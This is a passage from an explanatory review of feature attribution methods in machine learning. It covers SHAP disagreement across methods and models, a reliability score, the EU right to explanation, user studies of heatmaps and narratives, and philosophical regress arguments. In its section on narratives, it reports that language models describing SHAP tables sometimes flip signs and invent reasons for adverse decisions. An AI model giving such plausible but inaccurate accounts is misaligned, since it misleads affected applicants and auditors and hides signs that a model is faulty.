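Suppose two features have weights of 3 and 1 and values of 1 and 10. The gradient ranks the first feature higher, 3 to 1, while gradient times input ranks the second higher, 10 to 3. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature, and gradient times input measures how much each feature adds compared with a value of zero.

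Changing the reference data can have a similar effect within a single method. Bordt and colleagues show that it can move almost all of a SHAP attribution from one feature to another. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants 2 points per €1,000 of savings, plus 10 points if they belong to group B. Anna belongs to group A and has €3,000. The groups are equally large, and average savings are €5,000 in each.

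| Anna compared with | Score for savings | Score for group |
|---|---|---|
| Members of group A | −4 | 0 |
| All applicants | −4 | −5 |

The first row explains why Anna has fewer points than the average member of her own group, and the second explains why she has fewer than the average applicant. Only the second row shows that the model penalises her group.

Methods also differ in how they divide the effect of an interaction among features. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value differed only in this way in the first section's worked example, and they would have given identical scores for a linear model with the same baseline. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. This is what one would expect if interactions contribute to disagreement, but they didn't test that cause separately.

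In much of this disagreement, each method may correctly measure a different quantity. Data scientists still have to decide which quantity they need, and picking SHAP because it is popular skips that decision.

### Models that predict alike

Even with one method, the explanation can depend on which of several good models a developer chose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings across model types on 24 tabular datasets with 4 to 856 features. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a type of model can represent, such as decision trees or linear functions.

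For each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained three gradient boosting models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression, with three random seeds. On average, all five models predicted the same label for 68% of the test cases. Comparing every pair of models on these cases gave 93,510 rank correlations.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of gradient boosting | 0.71 to 0.73 |
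| Gradient boosting and random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Any of these and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, which the paper calls the Explanation Lottery. On an income dataset, XGBoost's main features were marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. Only the logistic regression explanation would give an auditor a reason to investigate sex discrimination. Some of this disagreement may come from correlated features, as with the two thermometers.

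The models agree less than the phrase "identical predictive behavior" in the paper's abstract suggests. They give the same label, but SHAP explains the number from which the label is derived. If one model puts the risk of default at 51% and another at 99%, the loan is refused either way, but SHAP divides a different amount among the features. Two models that gave the same number for every input would have identical exact SHAP values, provided that the reference data and the treatment of absent features were also the same. The disagreement therefore partly reflects real differences between the models that don't show in the labels.

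Thackshanaramana also used different explainers, TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, which can treat absent features differently. On five datasets, Thackshanaramana instead used LIME for all the models. The average correlation was 0.66 between tree models and 0.58 between tree models and logistic regression. That gap of 0.08 was smaller than the 0.26 gap for SHAP in the main study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, but using the same explainer throughout may also have contributed.

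To rule out randomness in training, Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost on the same data with another seed. The SHAP rankings of the two versions had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The paper presents this as its central result. But XGBoost uses no random sampling with default settings, so a new seed should produce the same model. The correlation of 1.000 therefore provides little evidence about how closely models of the same class agree.

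A further experiment with neural networks is more informative.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Attributions from two neural networks disagree almost as much as those from a neural network and a tree model. Thackshanaramana suspects that random starting weights are responsible and accepts that this complicates the account. The type of model clearly matters for trees and linear models, but the title's claim that it determines the explanation is too strong.

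### Why more data may not help

The paper also includes a theorem that, if the true relationship in the data contains an interaction, the average agreement between two tree models exceeds that between a tree and a linear model by at least some constant c > 0, however much data there is.

The argument begins with the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model, which is its weight times its distance from the average:

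φⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

No other feature appears in this formula, but a tree model can learn an interaction, and its scores then also depend on other features. Suppose it has learned the product x₁·x₂, where the two features are independent and average zero. At (2, 3), the output is 6 and each feature scores 3. At (2, −3), the output is −6 and each scores −3. The score of x₁ changes sign although x₁ is still 2, whereas a linear model would give x₁ the same score both times. According to the same argument, tree models trained on more data converge on the same function and hence on the same scores, while the linear model never learns the interaction.

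This explains well why the gap can persist, but Thackshanaramana is wrong that it disappears if there are no interactions. Suppose part of the outcome is x², with x spread evenly around zero. The best linear model gives x a weight of zero, so x's score is always zero, while a tree model can learn the curve and give x a large score. If another feature decides the label, both models still predict alike. Interactions are therefore only one reason why two types of model disagree, and any pattern that only one of them can represent may have the same effect.

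### A reliability score

Thackshanaramana proposes measuring the disagreement separately for each case. Take k models that predict the same label for an input x, rank the features by SHAP for each model, and average the rank correlations ρ over all pairs of models:

R(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ ρ(model i, model j), over all pairs i < j

For five models, this is the average of ten pairwise correlations. The paper recommends reporting the explanation with confidence if the average is above 0.7, treating it as tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and not considering any single model's explanation definitive below 0.5.

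To test the score R, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. It did in 89.2% of cases with R above 0.7 and in 34.1% of those with R below 0.5. A developer can therefore treat a low R as a sign that another reasonable model would probably have given different reasons. Thackshanaramana calls R a heuristic without formal guarantees and notes that the two percentages come from the same datasets used to set the thresholds.

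The score also depends on which models are in the pool. In the main study, the average correlation was 0.72 among the three kinds of gradient boosting but 0.57 among all five models. A developer who compared only boosting models would judge many more explanations reliable.

An attribution can be wrong even when R is 1, because an unsuitable baseline used for all the models can produce the same misleading ranking for each. When R is low, an explanation can still accurately describe the model that made the decision.

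R can also miss the difference that matters most to the person concerned. The paper gives these SHAP weights for a COMPAS defendant whom both models rate as high-risk, counting features it doesn't list as zero:

| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Age | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | 0 |
| Sex | 0.09 | 0.16 |
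| Race | 0 | 0.05 |

Thackshanaramana reports a rank correlation of 0.30, but for these six features it is 0.66. By the paper's threshold, the two explanations do not disagree substantially, although the main reason is the defendant's record in one and age in the other.

### When someone is owed a reason

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 27 February 2025, concerns a mobile phone operator in Austria that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay.

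The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result.

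Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that a list of SHAP values, though concise, doesn't tell the applicant what would have changed the result. The words "actually applied" also refer to the model that made the decision, even if an equally accurate one would have given other reasons, so R is a poor test of whether to give an explanation. Thackshanaramana suggests sending cases with a low R to human review instead of giving the applicant any model's explanation directly, but under the ruling the applicant would still be entitled to an explanation of the automated decision.

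Bordt and colleagues had argued three years earlier that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for such disputes. When a developer debugs her own model, everyone wants the most useful explanation, but a bank that refuses a loan has an interest in one that the applicant can't contest. The bank can choose the explanation method and its settings, the reference data, and even the model. In one of their experiments, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions for a diabetes dataset, yet the two models' SHAP values for the same person could differ considerably.

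The bank could compare Anna only with her own group and truthfully report that her low savings lowered her score by 4 points. An inspector who checked the calculation would find no error. The bank could also choose among counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a loan dataset with 20 features.

They conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. In Anna's case, the examiner could change the group from A to B, leave the savings as they are, and see the output rise by 10 points. Anna can't run this test, but a regulator could reduce the bank's discretion by fixing the method and the reference data before the bank makes any decisions. The bank would still choose the model, and the regulator would have to defend its choice of reference group.

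Under the ruling, a company that invokes trade secrecy has to submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This review could expose an explanation that contradicts the actual assessment, as the one in the Austrian case seems to have done. It would be harder to object to an accurate explanation that the company chose from several because it was the least likely to be contested.

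## Studies of people who use attributions

Whether Anna could use her SHAP values depends on her as well as on the bank's model. To test whether attributions help, researchers give people a task, show attributions to some of them, and compare the results. People who see an AI's answer with an explanation often do better than people who see neither, but the answer alone may account for that, so the fair comparison is with people who see only the answer.

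### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, call a person who tries to do this a meta-predictor. They collected data online from 1,150 people. Their three main experiments include 723 who passed the screening, with about 30 in each condition.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images labeled by a model, then predicted the model's labels for seven new images. Six groups also saw heatmaps while studying, with a different attribution method for each group. A seventh group saw no heatmaps, and an eighth saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, made without the model. Nobody saw heatmaps while predicting, because a heatmap can reveal the label.

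The models sorted huskies from wolves, two families of leaves, and kit foxes from red foxes. The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The leaves were hard to tell apart by shape, and the fox model often confused the two species. For the huskies and foxes, half the labels were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. Each figure below is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps.

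| Heatmap | Huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round, people who had studied GradCAM heatmaps predicted the husky model correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those without heatmaps. The gains on the leaves were smaller. The paper reports effect sizes (η²) showing that the condition accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy on the huskies and 4% on the leaves. Only SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant gain on both tasks, and no method helped with the foxes.

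Colin and colleagues' preferred explanation for why the heatmaps failed on the foxes is that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses but not what about that part matters. If a network tells foxes apart by their ears, the heatmap highlights the ears of both species, and the viewer still doesn't know whether pointed or round ears indicate a kit fox. Neither a lack of faithfulness nor visual clutter in the heatmaps explained the failure. They scored faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels, and the methods that did best on this test were among the least useful on the other two tasks.

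In support of this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The correlation is strong but rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. For example, the husky model's rule could be put into a word or two, and the fox model may not have had such a simple rule. The account is still plausible, and it shows how a faithful attribution can fail to help. A heatmap that highlights the ears is correct if the network uses the ears, but it leaves out what someone needs to know to predict the next label.

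### Catching a model's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people a more practical task. Each of 320 laypeople saw 30 images, along with the label a network had chosen for each and its confidence, and decided whether each label was right. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw heatmaps from GradCAM, and a third saw heatmaps from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. A fourth group saw heatmaps that outline the main object without using the classifier, and a fifth saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

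A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network fail. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Shown besides the label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
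| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM made practically no difference, and extremal perturbation significantly reduced accuracy on the dog images. The tests are hard, and someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on the dog images.

Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results to match how often each kind of unaltered image occurs in practice. On everyday images, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People shown confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown heatmaps up to 88.8%. The group whose heatmaps did not depend on the classifier shared in this gain, so people may have benefited from having the main object pointed out, without learning anything about the network.

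When identifying dog breeds, teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone, with or without heatmaps. The paper concludes that heatmaps hurt the teams, but much of the loss probably came from letting laypeople overrule the network on a subject they didn't know.

Eleven machine learning researchers did the same task on everyday images. The five who saw GradCAM explanations were right 68% of the time, and the six who saw similar images were right 77% of the time. No group saw only confidence scores, so we can't tell whether GradCAM helped.

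Developers usually choose between heatmap methods using automatic scores, and Nguyen and colleagues checked whether three popular scores predict how well people do with the heatmaps. All three measure how closely a heatmap matches a box people drew around the object. Their correlations with people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for GradCAM on everyday images and −0.12 to 0.07 in the other cases. The calculation used only correctly labelled images, where people can often recognise the object without a heatmap, so a weak correlation isn't very surprising. The pixel-removal test that Colin and colleagues used measures something different, but neither kind of score gives developers much reason to expect that a high-scoring heatmap will help anyone.

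### Doctors reading scans

Clinicians know more about their images than laypeople do about dog breeds, and an explanation may give them something to check. Yesil (October 2026) reported in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that visual annotations help doctors find bleeding in the brain. The trial behind the report appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, after Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

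The trial had 125 participants, 50 of them radiologists and the rest other doctors or trainees. Each reviewed 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time with such advice.

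This figure combines the effect of the annotations with the effect of being told the right answer, so it can't support the headline claim that explanations improved accuracy. Gaube and colleagues do report that annotated advice made readers less likely to reject correct predictions, especially in difficult cases with bleeding, and that rejecting correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. They call the additions annotations, not attributions, so the trial is evidence about marks on a scan in general.

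Its result also shows why better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. If doctors are too sceptical of an AI that is usually right, anything that makes them accept its advice more often will improve their accuracy, even if the marks have little to do with how the AI reached its answer.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that better separates the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of a heatmap. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added. The 0.8-point gain after adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and it could have come from having another look, since the heatmap was always shown last.

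### Turning scores into prose

Some readers can't understand attribution plots. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, participants found SHAP plots confusing, and one of them preferred written text. A language model can explain the SHAP explanation in text. It receives a table of each feature's value and SHAP score and writes a paragraph about why the predictive model made its decision.

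*How good is my story?* (2024) tests a language model's written explanation of a table of SHAP scores. It uses a second language model to extract what the explanation says about each feature, then compares that with the scores to find errors. The check doesn't cover general knowledge that the first model adds, such as a reason why older applicants might be safer borrowers, because nothing in the table confirms or refutes it.

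*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured how often narratives give the right value for a feature, the right sign (whether it counted for or against the outcome) and the right rank. Every language model tested got at least 90% of the values right on every dataset. The two most expensive models were the most accurate overall, while two small ones got only 71% to 76% of the signs right. Most rank errors put the correct top three features in the wrong order.

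Sign errors are more worrying because they follow a pattern. In 86% of them, the narrative presented a feature that favoured the person as a reason for the adverse decision. In a German credit dataset, having no checking account and having a "critical" credit history both counted in the applicant's favour, but the language models often described them as bad because they sound bad. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support a refusal, a model would invent a reason. Some social groups are more likely to have the feature values that trigger these errors, so the errors affect those groups more often.

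One of the main uses of attributions is to expose faulty models, such as the newsgroup classifier. A narrative that replaces odd reasons with plausible ones undermines this use by hiding the signs that a model is faulty.

Software can correct some of these errors automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a simple program finds mismatches in rank, sign or value, and a language model then looks up the correct entries and sends instructions for a rewrite. But a narrative that matches the table keeps any flaws in the table and adds no evidence that the attribution is right. If the bank compares Anna only with her own group, for example, even an accurate narrative will leave out the penalty for belonging to that group.

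### What readers get from the prose

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), over 90% of the laypeople surveyed found narratives of SHAP scores convincing. In a credit scoring example, people answered comprehension questions correctly significantly more often with the narratives than with SHAP values alone. Narratives can therefore help an applicant who can't read a plot understand the explanation, but this helps them understand the model only if the explanation is right.

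*ContextualSHAP* (2025) supplements SHAP plots with text tailored to the reader's background. Laypeople rated this easier to understand than the plot alone or the plot with generic text, while experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text. Narratives from *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system, scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP output, and covered 94% of the total SHAP attribution. Neither result measures whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

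In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did test narratives on tasks, but with language models as readers instead of people. A model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives of its SHAP scores, and the same two systems then acted as the readers. Over 2,730 judgements on five tasks, narratives never improved accuracy. When the inputs were unlike the training data, narratives seemed to make the readers less likely to notice that a prediction was unreliable.

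The first of the five tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. Readers had to guess which of four ranges each forecast's error fell in.

| Information besides the inputs and forecast | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP scores | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| SHAP scores and the model's average error | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| The same, plus a narrative | 39.2% | 3.92 |

Always choosing the most common range would have been right 48% of the time, so no version of the information helped much. SHAP scores also explain a forecast, not its error, so this task is an odd test of a narrative about them. The paper says that narratives inflate confidence, but the increase from 3.81 to 3.92 in this task was not statistically significant. The study also leaves open whether human readers would behave like these two language models.

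### Fluent explanations without attributions

Studies of people provide more evidence about prose that isn't based on attributions, including prose in which a language model explains its own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Twenty students worked alone. The other eighty saw an AI's answer to each puzzle, either by itself or with prose, an occlusion heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

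When the AI was wrong, people given prose rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people given probabilities. Each figure comes from 20 people who each saw four wrong AI answers, so the counts are 13 and 30 out of 80. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, the differences among the four kinds of support are not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The prose and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, with different puzzles selected for each, so even a significant gap wouldn't show that the format caused it.

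Total accuracy was 24.6% without AI and 53.5% to 60.5% in the four groups with AI, which again did not differ significantly from one another. The heatmap, a feature attribution, therefore had no measurable benefit over the AI's answer alone. In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Only their confidence rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

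Prose explanations did much better on logic questions from the US law school admission test. Another 80 students took part, 20 in each group, and the AI was again right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prose by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prose by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
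| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's prose has a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy. (The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error.) Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. The prompts also differed, with the AI commenting on every answer option for the logic questions but defending only its own choice for the puzzles. A reader who sees the case for each option can compare them, but this can't be the whole reason, because the experts' prose also covered every option and helped less.

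How easy an explanation is to check may matter more than whether it uses words. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the explanation was simpler than the task. People can check a comment on a logic question by rereading the question, but checking a description of a visual puzzle more or less requires solving the puzzle.

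The format of the prose matters for doctors as well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases without AI or with one of three kinds of language model output. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, an article in the trade publication HealthManagement, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

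### When a wrong answer comes with good reasons

The largest of these experiments compared written explanations with heatmaps. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. Each person judged every photograph with and without help from a classifier that was right on 10 of the 12. One group saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence, and the others also saw a GradCAM heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. The table shows how much this help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

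| Shown with the prediction | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| GradCAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heatmap had little effect. The written explanation made people follow the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing confidence alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the classifier was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, written explanations would reduce overall accuracy with a classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but the larger loss from written explanations when the classifier was wrong was significant (p = 0.035).

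GPT-4V, a separate model, wrote these explanations using the classifier's output. It could describe the mole and give textbook reasons for the label, but it hadn't made the diagnosis, so there was little reason to expect its explanations to match what the classifier had computed. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. The asymmetry was visible and is a recognised warning sign, but it supported the wrong diagnosis.

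Explanations therefore don't have to be faithful to persuade people, and they may not have to be good either. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right, written explanations with low ratings raised laypeople's accuracy 11.7 points more than heatmaps with low ratings did. People apparently responded to being given a fluent reason, regardless of its quality.

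Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, which the paper attributes to their expertise. Medical students relied on the AI more in the same task, which supports this. But the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which summarizes the version published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, their gain was 8.1 points smaller with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

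Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, to limit deference. In both experiments, when the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion first were more likely to never get a case right than those who answered first. Among laypeople, the difference averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the recommendation is supported more by what psychologists know about first impressions than by this trial.

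## The argument that explanations need explaining in turn

People in several of these experiments trusted explanations that gave them no good grounds for trust. According to one objection, post-hoc explanations can never supply such grounds, because every explanation needs another one behind it. Süzen (2020), in *Resolution of the dilemma in explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asks: "Who is going to explain the explainer?" Methods such as LIME build a second model to account for the first, and it seems that somebody must then account for the second. Spelled out, the argument is:

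1. Nobody should rely on an opaque model's output without an explanation of it.
2. The explanation comes from an explainer, which is a second model or procedure.
3. Nobody should rely on the explainer's output without a warrant, meaning good grounds for thinking it right.
4. Only a further explanation can supply this warrant.
5. The further explanation comes from another explainer, which needs a warrant in the same way.

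The chain has no end, so no explanation ever gives anyone grounds for relying on the original model.

Premise 2 fits LIME better than integrated gradients, which is calculated on the original model without a second model. This makes little difference to the argument, because people still need a reason to think the calculation answers their question.

Premise 4 is the doubtful one. The original model needs an explanation because it is opaque, but LIME's linear model has only a handful of coefficients, which anyone can read. Those coefficients may not describe the original model. People can investigate whether they do by comparing the two models' outputs, which doesn't require a further explanation.

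### When an endless chain does harm

Endless chains can be harmless. Every whole number has a successor, which has its own successor, and few people find this worrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates a harmful chain with a woman who borrows a bag of sugar from a neighbour, who borrowed it from another neighbour, and so on. If the chain ends, the sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, the woman has gained a bag of sugar without anyone losing one.

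If each explainer can only pass on warrant it gets from the next, an endless chain of explainers leaves the first attribution with none. Some philosophers reply that every link in such a chain is still explained by the next link, and that the only thing left unexplained is why the chain has anything to pass on. But an auditor wants to know whether the chain has any warrant to pass on.

However, the reason to trust an explanation doesn't have to come from another explanation. Zhou and colleagues could assess SHAP because they had built the task themselves, using planted watermarks. Their result would hold even if nobody could explain why SHAP did better than the other methods.

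Philosophers usually stop a regress of justification in one of two ways. Foundationalists look for something that doesn't get its support from another link in the chain. For attributions, the best candidate is the model's output on an altered input. Coherentists let beliefs support one another, much as Costa da Silva treats an area of an image as important when several methods highlight it. Agreement is the weaker support here, because the methods may share a fault.

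### Lipton's harmless regress

The philosopher Peter Lipton (2001), in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, argues that a chain of why-questions is harmless. The same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because the Moon spins once per orbit. One can reasonably ask why the spin and the orbit take the same time, but the first answer explains something even to a person who can't answer the second question. Lipton concludes that an explanation can provide understanding without being explained itself, because understanding is not like a substance that the explanation must have in order to pass it on.

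A correct attribution can therefore help explain an output even if nobody can explain the attribution, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the attribution. Lipton distinguishes understanding why something is true from having a reason to believe it. If a computer expert tells you that your hard disk is badly fragmented, you have an excellent reason to believe it but no idea why it happened. Lipton also notes that, in one sense of "reason", one claim gives a reason to believe another only if there is a reason to believe the first. He calls a chain of explanations harmless, but the argument against post-hoc methods is about reasons for belief.

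Lipton also allows what is explained to count as evidence for its explanation. A galaxy's motion away from us explains why its light is shifted towards red, and the red shift is an essential part of the evidence for the motion. Attributions can't get much support this way, because too many different attributions fit the same output, as the worked example in the first section showed.

La Malfa, Vadillo and colleagues (2025) use "why regress" differently from Lipton in *Fixed Point Explainability*. They take it to mean that questioning a good explanation again, with the same arguments, yields new insights. They use this idea to motivate applying an explainer repeatedly to its own output. For Lipton, the further question is optional and differs from the first. Someone who asks why the Moon's two periods are equal needs new facts about how the Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin, and won't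 get them by repeating the first question. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect that repeating an explainer will reveal anything about a model.

### Four requests in one

The regress argument is appealing partly because "explain the explanation" can mean four different requests. The SHAP value of −0.22 for the 43-year-old heart patient's age illustrates this.

| Request | What would satisfy it |
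|---|---|
| Say what produced the score | The model, the patient's data, the reference data, the way of filling in absent features and the number of samples |
| Say what the score means | Adding the patient's age lowers the output by 0.22, averaged over all orders in which the features could arrive |
| Show that the score is right | An exact calculation that gives the same value, or a test of the method on a similar model with a known answer |
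| Make the score clear to a reader | A chart or a plain sentence that this reader understands |

Only evidence that a score is right justifies trusting it. Answers to the other requests can help people look for that evidence. A record of how someone produced the score may reveal that they used too few samples, and people have to settle what a score means before they can check it. But the procedure can be bad even if the record of it is complete, and some of the language models' narratives reported wrong numbers in clear sentences. Methods that score how much one feature influences another's attribution also add detail about what produced a score without showing that it is right.

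Premise 4 seems plausible if one fails to distinguish these requests. People can reasonably ask what an explainer does and what its scores mean. Once they know both, they need evidence that the scores are right, and another explanation is seldom the best source of it.

### Simplifications that still explain

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends LIME against the charge that it produces mere rationalizations. As he reconstructs it, the charge is that LIME's linear model computes a different function from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs, so it probably doesn't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts both claims about LIME but denies that the conclusion follows, because many good scientific models also misrepresent what they describe.

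The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n, where R is a constant. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No gas is like that, but the law is roughly accurate in a wide range of conditions, and learning it helps students understand gases better.

Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. Fleisher describes three ways they help and finds all three in LIME. They make a model simple enough to understand, flag factors that make no difference by setting them to zero, and draw attention to one causal pattern by suppressing others. Since a plain mistake can also simplify a model, Fleisher counts these benefits as evidence only when the model also fits the observations and makes useful predictions.

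His defence depends mostly on this condition. Physicists can measure the pressure of a gas, and they know when the law fails. With LIME, somebody has to check for each prediction whether the linear model matches the original model near that input. The match can be poor, as it was for x₁ + x₁·x₂².

The comparison with idealized scientific laws is weakest when it comes to flagging what was left out and why. A physicist knows that molecules attract each other and that the ideal gas law leaves this out because it hardly matters. But if LIME greys out a patch of a photograph, the viewer can't tell whether the patch makes no difference or whether LIME dropped it to keep the explanation short.

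Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) makes a similar defence with an everyday example. A driver can truthfully explain that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch pedal, without mentioning the mechanics. Leaving out details does harm only if they affect what someone should change to get a different result. The post concedes that this raises the question of how anyone can tell when a method has left out such a detail.

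### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The harshest criticism comes from law, where Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" and a kind of fool's gold. They object that such explanations are not unique, are not sincere and come after the fact. To blame or praise people for a decision, we usually need to know their actual reasons. A post-hoc explainer produces reasons that fit the decision but may not be the ones behind it. Babic and Cohen argue that such reasons can't support blame and often can't help people plan what to do next.

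A program has no intention to deceive, so it is odd to expect sincerity from it. The real charge is that the stated factors may not have made the difference, and anyone who can run the model can test this. If a bank gives low income as the reason for a refusal, and a higher income reverses the decision, then income did make a difference, even though the explanation came afterwards. The objection that explanations aren't unique is harder to answer, because a bank can choose among several accurate ones, as in Anna's case.

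Fleisher and his opponents disagree less than their language suggests. He holds that understanding comes in degrees, so a rough approximation can be valuable. But he also says that if a bank owes an applicant a justification and cites her low income, her income must really have driven the decision.

### Reliability in place of explanation

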